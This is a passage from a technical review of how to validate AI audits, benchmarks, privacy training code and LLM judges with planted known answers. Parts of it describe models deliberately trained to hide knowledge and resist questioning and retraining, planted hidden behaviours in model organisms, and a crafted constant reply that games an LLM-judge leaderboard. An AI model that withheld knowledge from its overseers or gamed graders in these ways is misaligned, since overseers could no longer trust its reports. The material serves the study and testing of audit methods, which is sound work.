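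Some traces can be found without access to activations. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examines document-trained AuditBench models based on Qwen. Of 18,584 responses, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, although the prompts did not ask the model to play PRISM-4. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the flattery model answered that it was PRISM-4's habit of offering personal praise. Independent researchers commenting on the post described a tool that finds such leaks by looking for text to which the trained model assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. They report an average detection rate of 73% on AuditBench, compared with 58.0% for the best tool in the original study. A future model that conceals its aims would probably not leak documents about them, so these results are only weak evidence that the tool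 would detect one.

The obvious remedy is to mix ordinary text into the training data. Minder and colleagues found that adding one part ordinary text to ten parts training documents already weakened the traces considerably. With equal parts of each, their agent could no longer reliably identify the subject, though some models also learned the planted facts less well.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found mixing less dependable. They planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven training methods. Because a stronger habit is easier to find, whatever the method, they adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the habit clearly harder for an activation oracle to detect in two of eight comparisons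 and clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

Even with matched strength, the tools' success varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of methods changed between habits. The order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training does not explain the variation. A tool's score on one model organism therefore depends partly on how that organism was built.

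### Damage that changes what the tools recover

Planting can also harm the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that developers have mostly checked whether the behaviour is present and neglected everything else. They propose three criteria, each measured against the original model:

| Criterion | Measures |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is installed | How often it appears with its trigger, and how rarely without |
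| General abilities survive | Scores on knowledge tests, and the quality of chat answers |
| Outputs stay natural | Whether a judge can tell the model's written reasoning from the original's, and whether activation differences reveal the planted behaviour |

They applied these to two published collections. One, Pando, contains small models that follow a hidden rule, for instance when deciding whether to buy a car. The developers had trained the models to answer only yes or no. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model asked to explain its decision gave no reasons. An auditor would learn nothing from that, but the silence is an unintended side effect of the training, not concealment. Across 80 Pando models, chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's level and the naturalness of the reasoning to 46.7%.

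Wang and colleagues retrained the same rules into fresh copies using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers instead of imitating one answer. This repaired much of the damage. The retraining also affected the *logit lens*, an interpretability tool that translates activations in the middle of a network into the words they most favour. The lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Among 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, the lens's success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge and 0.61 with chat quality.

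Minder and colleagues found that a narrow plant can leave traces that make it too easy to find. Damage to the model can have the opposite effect, making a behaviour harder to read than it would be in a healthy model. Lowering every success rate therefore doesn't correct for unrealistic plants.

The effect was unpredictable in a third collection. Wang and colleagues trained medical biases into Llama 3.1 8B, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 versions that had learned their bias. They applied a refinement of the logit lens to each version and counted how many of the words it surfaced were related to the bias. For the racial bias, the tool surfaced more related words in versions with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). For a bias towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, it surfaced fewer in versions with better chat quality (−0.40).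 These are correlations, so something else about the training could explain both the damage and the tools' success.

Their advice is to use DPO rather than imitation, to avoid mixing in chat data without a specific reason, and to blend the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) W₀ + q W₁

Here W₀ are the original weights, W₁ are the weights after planting, and q is between 0 and 1. In one model biased by patients' age, the behaviour was as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but too rare at 0.6 and below. As q fell, medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning moved back towards the original model's.

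In all six comparisons, mixing in chat data made the medical models' reasoning less natural, because the models picked up habits such as bullet points from the added conversations. The advice on chat data seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, but these models had almost no activation traces for mixing to reduce. Where the traces are strong, mixing may still be worthwhile despite the less natural reasoning. A developer can measure both the traces and the effect on reasoning before deciding.

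Arcadia Alignment tested a wider range of model organisms and found that most had less consistent preferences than the original models and followed instructions less well. One AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. An AuditBench developer replied to the post that their team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning and based its main results on Llama. Another commenter found most of the evidence weak, since a model trained to be poetic will naturally follow precise instructions less well. That objection is fair for behaviours that conflict with the test, but it doesn't apply to the leaked documents, which the researchers who built the leak-finding tool consider a particular problem for testing audits.

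### Making the behaviour hard to extract

A realistic plant may still be too easy to expose. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study models trained to withhold knowledge. If a few questions are enough to get the answer out, a method's success shows only that the model hid it poorly. Training may also destroy the knowledge, in which case a method that recovers nothing may still be sound.

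They therefore want a model that withholds only what its overseer could not find alone, keeps withholding under pressure, and can be shown to still have the knowledge. The model's task was to find security flaws in computer code. The original model found 71.2% of the hard flaws. After training on demonstrations of withholding, it reported none when asked directly, but 45.1% when another model questioned it over ten turns. Two further stages of training, to resist questioning and to resist retraining, reduced this to zero. The hard flaws still appeared in the model's private reasoning about as often as in the original's, so it had kept the knowledge.

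Retraining on unrelated conversations is a common way to break such behaviour. The final model reported only 3.3% of the hard flaws after 64 steps of this retraining, but 40% after 512. Finke and colleagues had trained the model against several of the methods they then tested, and an unfamiliar method might work better. The model also follows a rule about which flaws to report and does not pursue a larger goal, so it is a poor stand-in for a scheming model.

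Making a model's hidden flaws hard to extract is a separate aim from making the model realistic. A discussion of *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case models, which put an upper limit on how hard a problem is and need not be realistic, from models built to resemble the real case. Finke and colleagues' model is closer to the first kind. A method that extracts its hidden flaws has passed a hard test, but one that fails to do so may still work on real models.

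### Behaviours that nobody planted

Of these studies, the one by Szablewski and colleagues most closely imitates an unplanned behaviour. They took the preference data from one stage of an open model's original training, altered some of it to fit the planted habit, and ran that stage again. This made the habit part of the model's normal training instead of a late addition. Activation oracles identified it in 10.8% of trials on average, compared with 41.1% for all their directly trained models. The researchers expect behaviours acquired even earlier in training to be harder still to detect, but they have not tested this.

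Habits were also hard to find when a different model learned them from the outputs of a DPO-trained one. The detection rate fell to about 6%, and this method took far fewer resources than repeating a training stage. One possible reason for the drop is that the second model learned from natural-looking answers rather than text written to demonstrate the habit. These models have only about a billion parameters and their habits are harmless, so the figures may not carry over to large models with dangerous aims. They still suggest that success rates on ordinary planted behaviours overestimate success on behaviours that arise by themselves.

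How much a clean audit tells us depends heavily on which detection rate we use. In the best case, where the audit never raises a false alarm, the ratio for null results given at the start implies that finding nothing lowers the odds of a hidden behaviour by a factor of 1 / (1 − d), where d is the detection rate. That factor is about 7.5 at the 86.6% rate that text completion achieved on the easiest AuditBench models, but only about 1.3 at the 22.2% average on the hardest ones, which is very weak evidence. For an unplanned behaviour, nobody knows which rate is closer, or whether the true rate is lower than both.

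A failure to find a planted behaviour can be more informative than a success. If a tool misses a frequent, recently trained behaviour in an otherwise normal model, there is little reason to trust it on a subtler one. That inference requires the checks that Wang and colleagues propose, since damage to the model could also explain the failure. A success supports a narrower claim, that the audit can find this kind of behaviour when it has been deliberately trained in this way. Success across several training methods, including the hard ones, would support a broader claim.

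Behaviours found in ordinary models also provide some evidence. One of Anthropic's auditing agents discovered seven of ten planted behaviours and also found unplanned ones in Claude 4, such as a tendency to drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. These findings show that the method can detect behaviours nobody planted, but not how many it missed. Finke and colleagues also point to research on models that censor certain subjects. Such a model withholds knowledge that it acquired in normal training, and outsiders can often check the facts independently. Researchers can therefore test against a known answer without planting one, but only for the kind of secret that somebody already knows about.

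## Known answers for training code, benchmarks and graders

An evaluation depends on both the model and the software around it. Training code produces the weights, a benchmark sets the tasks, and a grader scores the answers. Each can fail without raising an error, and experimenters can test each on cases where they already know the correct result.

### Canaries in the training data

Models can memorise training examples, which is a problem when the data are private. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. The smaller ε is, the less a model can reveal about any single example.

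To provide this guarantee, training code limits how much each example can change the weights, then adds enough random noise to hide the change. A mathematical proof supplies the value of ε, but it applies only if the code follows the algorithm in the proof. A canary audit tests whether it does:

1. Choose a distinctive example, the canary, such as an image with the wrong label.
2. Train many models on the ordinary data, and as many again on the same data plus the canary.
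3. Guess which models trained on the canary, for instance by picking those whose error on it is below a threshold.
4. Measure how often the guess is "yes" for models that had the canary (the true-positive rate) and for models that did not (the false-positive rate).

Guessing "yes" is one of the outcomes that the guarantee covers, so it can be at most e^ε times as likely with the canary as without it. Ignoring δ, a tiny allowance for exceptions that most versions of the guarantee include, this means

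ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

Suppose that, after allowing for chance, the true-positive rate is at least 30% and the false-positive rate is at most 1%. Their ratio is then at least 30, so ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4. A claimed ε of 1 would allow a ratio of only 2.7, so the claim is false. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) also calculates a bound from the "no" guesses and reports the larger of the two. In this example the second bound is ln(0.99 / 0.70), or about 0.35, so the reported bound would still be 3.4.

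Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) used such an audit in *Debugging Differential Privacy* to expose a bug in backpropagation clipping, a published training method. The method was reported to reach 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with an ε of 0.21. They planted one mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in the corner, and trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without. They guessed that the digit was present for 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of those trained without it, a ratio of about 28. With an ε of 0.21, the ratio should be at most about 1.23. Even with very cautious confidence limits, the true ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

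They had picked the canary and the threshold in preliminary runs, then discarded those models so that the choice could not bias the result. They also note that 1,000 models, which take about eight hours to train on one GPU, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

The cause was a mistake with the batch size, the number of examples the code processes at once. The code divided each example's gradient by the batch size before limiting it, then divided by the batch size again when calculating how much noise to add. With batches of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The models would not have looked wrong, because less noise makes a model more accurate. Correcting the noise reduced accuracy considerably. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes.

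An audit of this kind can refute a privacy claim but cannot confirm one, because the guarantee covers every possible training example, and a different canary or a better way of guessing might have revealed more. Planting bugs of known size can measure the audit's sensitivity. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) trained models with too little noise, so that the true ε was higher than the reported 1.27. An audit that used the whole trade-off between the two kinds of error detected the problem when the true ε was 1.57. Audits based directly on ε and δ, as in the formula above, still missed it at 2.17.

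### Auditing with one training run

Few teams can afford to train a large model even twice for an audit. A one-run audit instead trains one model with many canaries. As *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes it, the auditor creates a set of canaries and includes a random selection in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses that the canaries with the lowest error were in the data and those with the highest error were not, and makes no guess about the rest. If each canary had a 50% chance of inclusion and ε is 1, the guesses would be right at most 73% of the time on average, so a much better record over many guesses refutes a claimed ε of 1.

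One-run audits can catch serious bugs. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) tested a real program that divided gradients by the batch size too early, a bug similar to the one in backpropagation clipping. Its audit, with access to the training internals, found the privacy violation at every claimed privacy level (ε), while an earlier one-run method found it only when the claimed ε was small.

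Subtler errors are still hard to detect. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts the pixels of canary images to make them easier to detect after training. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) compared two kinds of designed canary with random and mislabelled images. At ε = 10, the designed canaries gave clearly higher bounds. At ε = 1, every kind gave a bound close to zero, and the results varied a lot between runs. A moderate bug in code meant to provide strong privacy could therefore go unnoticed. Better statistics may help. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) proves that a canary's score approaches a normal distribution, and uses this to calculate a bound without counting correct guesses.

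The canaries also have to reach the stage under test. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* planted 500 mislabelled images to test a defence that filters the training data. The filter removed about 75% of them, which greatly reduced the measured bound. This shows the defence works on mislabelled images, but more ordinary-looking canaries might get through.

Some tests can find bugs without training a model. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) runs library code on two datasets that differ in one record, and checks whether an intermediate result changes by more than the code's declared limit. It found bugs in several widely used open-source libraries. In one library, a particular setting reduced the noise to zero, which removed the privacy protection.

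### A solution that must pass and an agent that must fail

Many benchmarks give an AI agent a task, such as fixing a program or changing a booking, and check the result automatically. Two controls test this check: a correct reference solution must get full marks, and an agent that does nothing must get zero.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, showed what can happen without the second control. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent should refuse requests that break the rules, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. For these requests, the benchmark checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. A do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, a leading model at the time,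 had scored 35% on the airline tasks. Another agent, which replied to every request with the entire database, scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks, because some tasks only required the answer to appear somewhere in the reply.

Nine of the ten benchmarks assessed had not reported the score of any trivial agent, and four had no program that could solve the tasks automatically. One of those four, OSWorld, tests whether agents can use a computer. Websites had changed since its release, so 13 of its 46 web-browser tasks no longer worked, and one agent's score on that section was 28 percentage points too low. Rerunning a reference solution before each evaluation would have revealed the broken tasks.

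Both problems still occur. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested 146 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found that doing nothing earned full marks on 23. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work from a command line, the reference solution failed on 22 of 66 tasks on their machines and produced no verdict on ten more. They attributed these failures to their own set-up and excluded the tasks. If they had not run the reference solutions, they would have counted those tasks against the agent.

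The same two controls also work for benchmarks of scientific software. OpenProblems, a project that compares methods for analysing single cells, requires both for every task. Its *Safeguards* explains that the positive control returns the solution itself or, if no perfect solution exists, something close to perfect on at least one measure. The negative control returns random information. Every real method should score between the two, and a score outside that range means the method or the measure is faulty. The controls also make scores easier to interpret. An accuracy of 0.60 is impressive if random output gets 0.10 and the solution gets 0.65, but poor if random output gets 0.58.

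### Nearly right and differently right

A benchmark that rejects an empty answer may still accept a bad one. Testing this requires *near-misses*, which are reference solutions with one thing wrong, and *equivalents*, which are correct but differ from the reference solution.

| Input | Correct result | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | The task is broken, or the check is too strict |
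| Equivalent | Pass | The check demands details that the task left open |
| Near-miss | Fail | The check overlooks a requirement |
| Nothing | Fail | The task rewards inaction |

Zhang and colleagues made near-miss solutions for τ²-bench by removing one step from the reference solution or slightly changing one value. The benchmark accepted at least one near-miss on 33 tasks where it had correctly rejected an agent that did nothing, and it rejected only 53% of the near-misses on average. It did not reject any equivalent solutions. In DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, they removed one block of changes at a time from the reference solution, and at least one incomplete version still got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks. One task in Agents' Last Exam involves assigning transactions to customers, but its check compares only five totals, so a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer"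 gets full marks.

They used an AI agent to look for such faults by reading the benchmarks' code. As controls, they gave the agent a check written to be correct, where it reported nothing, and one with a planted defect, which it found. They counted a suspected fault as confirmed only if they ran a wrong or correct solution through the real check and it scored as the agent had predicted. For Agents' Last Exam, they tested 70 suspected faults this way and confirmed 36. Most of the other tests were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks on their machines.

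Near-misses matter even more when AI writes the benchmark. *Screen2Bench* (2026) turns screen recordings into computer tasks and compares them with tasks from a simpler method. When both methods used Claude Opus 5.5, 40 of the simpler method's 46 tasks were faulty, mainly because their checks accepted wrong results. Three of the 40 *Screen2Bench* tasks were faulty. *GameLogicBench* (2026) uses similar controls to decide which tasks to admit. Each task must accept a correct program and a differently written one with the same behaviour, and must reject a program with common mistakes and every version that lacks one required ability.

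Equivalent solutions are harder to produce, because someone has to think of another way to solve the problem. SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, shows the problem with relying on one reference solution. Zhang and colleagues ran the original human fixes for 140 of its tasks, and all of them passed. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that its o3 model had often failed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular details of the original fix. One required a function called get_annotation, which the task description didn't mention. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

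A reference solution also cannot reveal an error it shares with the benchmark. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) requires each negative control to fail on exactly the point it targets, but acknowledges that agreement between a scorer and its reference solution shows only internal consistency. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, describe one such error in the tools that benchmarks provide to agents. In MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system, the agent receives a message that its orders were carried out, but no code changes any record. The grader accepts the message as evidence, so a reference solution passes.

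The other example is a τ²-bench tool that adds data to a customer's mobile plan. According to its description, the line must be active, but someone had disabled that check in the code, so the tool also works on suspended lines. No reference solution uses it on a suspended line, so running the reference solutions doesn't reveal the missing check. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 test cases that use the tool on suspended lines. The benchmark rewarded every improper top-up, and after they repaired the tool, the benchmark marked the correct behaviour as a failure.

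### Giving a grader planted errors

When no program can check an answer, researchers often use a language model as the judge. The simplest negative control is a constant reply that ignores the question, which should score poorly. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a constant reply designed to exploit the judge on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The reply achieved an 86.5% win rate, a top-ranked score at the time.

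More realistic tests plant errors in good answers. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started with 193 correct runs from MedAgentBench and made 416 faulty copies, each with one clinical error, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory test. Six language models then judged the copies and the originals separately. Ghafouri's main measure, *discrimination*, is the share of faulty copies flagged minus the share of their correct originals flagged. A judge that flags everything scores zero. These are the averages for judges told to examine each step:

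| What the judge saw | Discrimination, final answer unchanged by the error | Discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the answer could not detect an error that left it unchanged, yet they flagged more than half of the correct runs. Without those correct originals for comparison, the judges' many flags on faulty runs could have looked like successful detection. Reordering fields or adding a trailing zero made little difference to the verdicts, so the judges were not reacting to just any edit.

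When given all the information, the six judges missed between 4% and 29% of the errors. On average they missed 5% of skipped laboratory tests but 51% of cases where the agent misreported a clinical value. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and in nine of them the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway. MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, was the only judge to miss any tenfold overdoses, and it missed four of nine.

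The benchmark's own rule-based grader caught 91% of the errors but accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory test. Stricter rules caught all 38 but missed every wrong clinical code. Flagging a run when either the stricter rules or a majority of judges rejected it caught 97% of all errors. Combining only the judges helped much less because they tended to make the same mistakes.

Access to evidence also matters outside medicine. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges that saw only a news summary had a balanced accuracy of 0.565, where 0.5 is chance. Giving them a correct reference summary did not help (0.552). Across the study's datasets, showing judges the source material raised the share of errors they caught by about 32 percentage points.

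Some errors are hard to catch even with the full context. *EngTrace* (2025) tests judges of engineering calculations by planting a wrong digit or a wrong principle in 120 correct solutions. A judge gets credit only if it flags the altered step and accepts the original one. A separate comparison used naturally occurring mistakes made by models. For most of those models, each judge accepted 90–97% of the incorrect steps it saw.

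A grader's instructions can suggest further tests. The judge for MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, is instructed to accept numbers within 5% of the correct value. Zhang and colleagues gave it values 4% off, and it wrongly rejected them on 100 of 500 tasks. It also accepted values 6% off on 40 tasks and rejected a correct paraphrase on 47. When they submitted the same input twice with the judge's temperature set to zero, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks.

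### Correcting an observed rate

Planted errors give a grader's hit rate, the share of faulty answers it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers it flags. With both, an experimenter can estimate how many answers are really faulty. The flags come from two sources:

observed rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

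Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the corrected figure with a confidence interval.

Among Ghafouri's judges, Gemma 3 27B had a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, while gpt-oss 120B had rates of 96% and 14%. If a hospital had both judges review the same new set of runs, Gemma might flag 12% and gpt-oss 23%, nearly twice as many. To correct each figure, the hospital would subtract the judge's false-alarm rate, then divide by the difference between its hit rate and false-alarm rate, which is 0.82 for both judges. The corrected figures are (0.12 − 0.03) / 0.82 and (0.23 − 0.14) / 0.82, which are both 11%.

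The correction estimates how many runs are faulty but doesn't identify them. When faults are rare, most warnings can be false alarms. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs had a fault, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

The formula also gives unstable estimates when the judge is poor, with a hit rate close to its false-alarm rate (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). With a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 55%, an observed rate of 57% implies a true rate of 40%, while 58% implies 60%. For the judges that saw only the final answer, the two rates were practically equal, so no correction could recover the true rate.

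Finally, the formula works only if the judge makes errors as often on the real answers as it did in the test. That may not hold if the answers come from a different model, or if the real faults differ in kind from the planted ones. Ghafouri's judges caught 84% of all planted errors on average, with false alarms on 6% of correct runs. If they flagged 12% of new runs, the formula would give a true rate of about 8%. But if the real faults were all misreported values, of which the judges caught only 49%, the true rate would be 14%. Having people label a sample of the real answers avoids this assumption, but when faults are rare, the sample must be large to measure what share of them the judge catches.

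## How large and how many planted effects

Even a broken pipeline may find a planted effect if the effect is large enough, and a handful of recoveries is weak evidence of the true recovery rate. The experimenter therefore has to choose how large the planted effects should be, how many to plant, and which results will count as a pass.

### A bug that passes a significance test

Suppose a team compares two language models on 1,000 prompts each. To test their analysis script, they simulate answers in which model A is right 20% of the time and model B 30%, a planted difference of 10 percentage points. The script joins the table of answers to a table of model names, and a fault in the join gives half the rows a random model name.

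Half of those random names are right by luck. Each group therefore contains 75% of its own model's answers and 25% of the other's:

A: 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 30% = 22.5%

B: 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 20% = 27.5%

The script reports a difference of about 5 points, with a standard error of

√(0.225 × 0.775 / 1,000 + 0.275 × 0.725 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points

The estimate is 2.6 standard errors above zero (p ≈ 0.01), so the faulty script passes if the team checks only for a significant difference. It would pass that check on about 74% of simulated datasets.

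The faulty script fails a test on size, however, because its estimate of 5 points is also 2.6 standard errors below the planted 10. One dataset isn't enough for this test, since the faulty script's estimate would fall within two standard errors of 10 about a quarter of the time by chance. But the team can simulate 20 new datasets and average the estimates, which cuts the standard error to 1.9 / √20, or about 0.4 points. An average near 5 is then more than 11 standard errors too low. The datasets have to be new because rerunning the script on the same answers would repeat the same sampling error.

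### Setting the pass criterion

Before running the test, the team should write down what counts as a pass for the estimate's size, sign and stated uncertainty. For size, they could require the 95% confidence interval for the average to lie entirely between 8 and 12 points. A sound script would pass about 99% of the time. A fixed range works better than requiring only that the estimate not differ significantly from 10, because a noisier pipeline would pass the significance test more easily.

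The sign matters because a script that swaps the two model names reports −10 points. That result is five standard errors from zero, so it passes a two-sided significance test.

The team can check the uncertainty by comparing the standard error that the script reports with the spread of the 20 estimates. This check is rough because, if the true standard error is 1.9 points, the measured spread will usually fall between 1.3 and 2.5. It can reveal a standard error that is wrong by a factor of two, but not one that is off by 20%. For Bayesian software, simulation-based calibration (SBC) is a more thorough check.

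A criterion needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, split OLMo-3's internal signal for refusing a request into contributions from the model's components. The contributions should add up to the whole signal, so the ratio of their sum to the signal should be 1. The original check required only a ratio of at least 0.90, so a ratio of 3.05 passed. The calculation had left out a normalisation step that OLMo-3 applies to each block's output. Including the step brought the ratio to 0.9999, and the check now accepts only values from 0.90 to 1.10.

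Negative controls also need a criterion for effect size. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests a program that infers a missing quantity, such as a charge, when measured inputs and outputs do not balance. When the criterion was based only on significance, small calibration errors caused false alarms. Requiring the imbalance to exceed the scale of the noise removed them, and the program still recovered a hidden charge of 1.200 as 1.192. Large samples make this problem worse. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out that, with thousands of trials, a confidence interval can exclude zero even if a model's reports about itself are barely more accurate than chance.

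An answer with no content can pass some criteria. *Null Controls* gives the example of simplifying a physical system to a few variables that should predict their own future. A "simplification" that turns every state into zero predicts its own future perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. It failed a second criterion, that the simplification preserve certain observable quantities, on all 129. On 24 artificial systems with known answers, the two criteria together accepted every correct simplification, but supplying the right answer to the last step of a pipeline tests only that step. When a program had to find the simplifications itself, only 17 of the 24 passed.

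### Finding the detection threshold

A single plant tests the pipeline at a single strength. Planting at several strengths, including zero, gives a dose-response curve like Kepler's recovery curve. These are the expected results for the two-model example, with model A always at 20%:

| Planted difference (points) | Sound script reports a significant difference | Script with the faulty join does | Average estimate with the faulty join |
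|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 9% | 1 |
| 4 | 58% | 19% | 2 |
| 6 | 89% | 36% | 3 |
| 10 | Over 99% | 74% | 5 |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 10 |

If "reliably" means 80% of the time, the detection threshold is about

(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% detection rate. The threshold is about 5.3 points for the sound script and about 11 for the faulty one. Statisticians call the calculated figure the minimum detectable effect. The calculation assumes that the pipeline works, whereas planted effects measure what it can detect with its bugs included.

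The threshold is useful only when compared with the effect the team expects in the real question. If they expect 4 points, even the sound script will miss it 42% of the time, and they would need about 1,700 prompts per model to detect it 80% of the time. Sampling more answers to each prompt can also help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example in which this lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.

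Detecting a planted effect ten times larger than the real one proves little about a pipeline's sensitivity. Suppose the team plants a 40-point effect, and a bug removes three quarters of any effect. The script still reports a highly significant 10-point effect. But the same bug would shrink the real 4-point difference to 1 point, which the script would detect less than a tenth of the time. A strong planted effect is useful for measuring precisely what share of the effect remains, because sampling error is small relative to it. But it cannot reveal a rule that discards small effects, such as the ten-point minimum in *Measurement Under Selection*.

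Engineers have long tested aircraft and spacecraft inspectors on metal specimens with cracks of known size. *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) recommends crack sizes that range from rarely detectable to consistently detectable. It also favors cracks made by repeated loading over machined notches, which vary less than real cracks. AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, part of a handbook on damage-tolerant design, advises using at least 60 cracks, spread evenly over the sizes of interest, when inspectors report only whether they found a crack. Cracks that everyone finds or everyone misses add very little information about how the chance of detection changes with crack size.

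Some studies report how little their null results can rule out. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which studies how AI agents recover from tools that fail silently, ran six control comparisons and found a difference of less than three points in each. It calculates minimum detectable effects of 17 to 23 points and warns against reading the null results as evidence of equality. Its confidence intervals are narrower than those figures suggest. One runs from −2.6 to 7.9 points, which is consistent with a modest effect but not with one of 17 points. The minimum detectable effect is most useful for planning, while the interval is a better guide to which effects the collected data can rule out.

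Panossian's study of rewritten theories had a problem that was harder to solve. Panossian rules out two technical explanations for the null result, but acknowledges that without a positive control the study has "no measured floor" on what it could have found.

More data will not always lower the threshold. Reblitz-Richardson tried to change how often a Llama model refused requests by swapping activations between prompts, and got erratic results. The model already refused at least 83% of the time on those prompts, so there was little room for an increase. Calculations from the saved data showed that no feasible sample size would resolve the effect, which avoided a larger run. The same limit would apply to an effect planted in a benchmark where both models score 98%.

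### A null result with a stated limit

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) used a dose-response test to limit what could be concluded from a null result. The study trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97 and saved checkpoints during training. It then continued training from each checkpoint with and without a brief disturbance, which tripled the setting that pulls weights towards zero. It tested whether measurements of a network's internals could identify checkpoints from different training runs that would respond alike to the disturbance.

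Checkpoint matches that used fifteen internal measurements were 16.1% closer in response than matches based only on ordinary quantities, such as the loss and the size of the weights. This improvement was not evidence that the measurements could match checkpoints across runs. Truong shuffled between runs the part of the measurements that the ordinary quantities could not predict, and in 30 of 100 shuffles, the shuffled versions did at least as well as the real ones.

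To find out whether this test could have detected useful information, Truong added some. The signal was the part of each checkpoint's response that the ordinary quantities could not predict. A strength of 1 meant adding as much signal as a measurement already had unexplained variation. Truong reran the whole analysis, including the shuffles, at each strength:

| Strength of the added signal | Improvement in matching |
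|---|---|
| 0 (the real measurements) | 16.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.2% |
| 0.5 | 17.6% |
| 1 | 27.2% |
| 2 | 34.6% |
| 4 | 32.5% |

At strength 0.5, 19.7% of shuffled versions still did at least as well. At strength 1 this fell to 1.6%, and it stayed there at higher strengths. Truong therefore set the detection threshold at strength 1, which is 0.710 on a scale that also applies to the real measurements. The signal in the real measurements was 0.092 on that scale, 7.7 times weaker than the threshold.

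The null result is therefore evidence against a signal of 0.710 or more, and Truong claims nothing about weaker ones. The added signal was linear, so the test doesn't rule out non-linear signals. In the abstract, Truong is a little more confident, calling insensitivity "an unlikely explanation" for the negative result. That is fair for strong signals, but the test would probably have missed a signal as weak as the one Truong measured, so the fifteen measurements may still be slightly useful for matching. The 0.710 threshold is also approximate, because Truong tried no strengths between 0.5 and 1.

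### Pairing a plant with a shuffle

Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *SeqMaestro*, built both kinds of control into a program that looks for features of DNA and RNA sequences that predict a biological outcome. One part of the program checks how reliable each feature is by testing whether the selection would pick it again from other halves of the data, and whether it is associated with the outcome in sequences held back from training.

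For the negative control, the program shuffles the labels, and no features should then pass the checks. For the positive control, it chooses five real features and simulates labels that depend moderately on them. These five should rank at the top of the first check and pass the second. If either control fails, the run cannot proceed.

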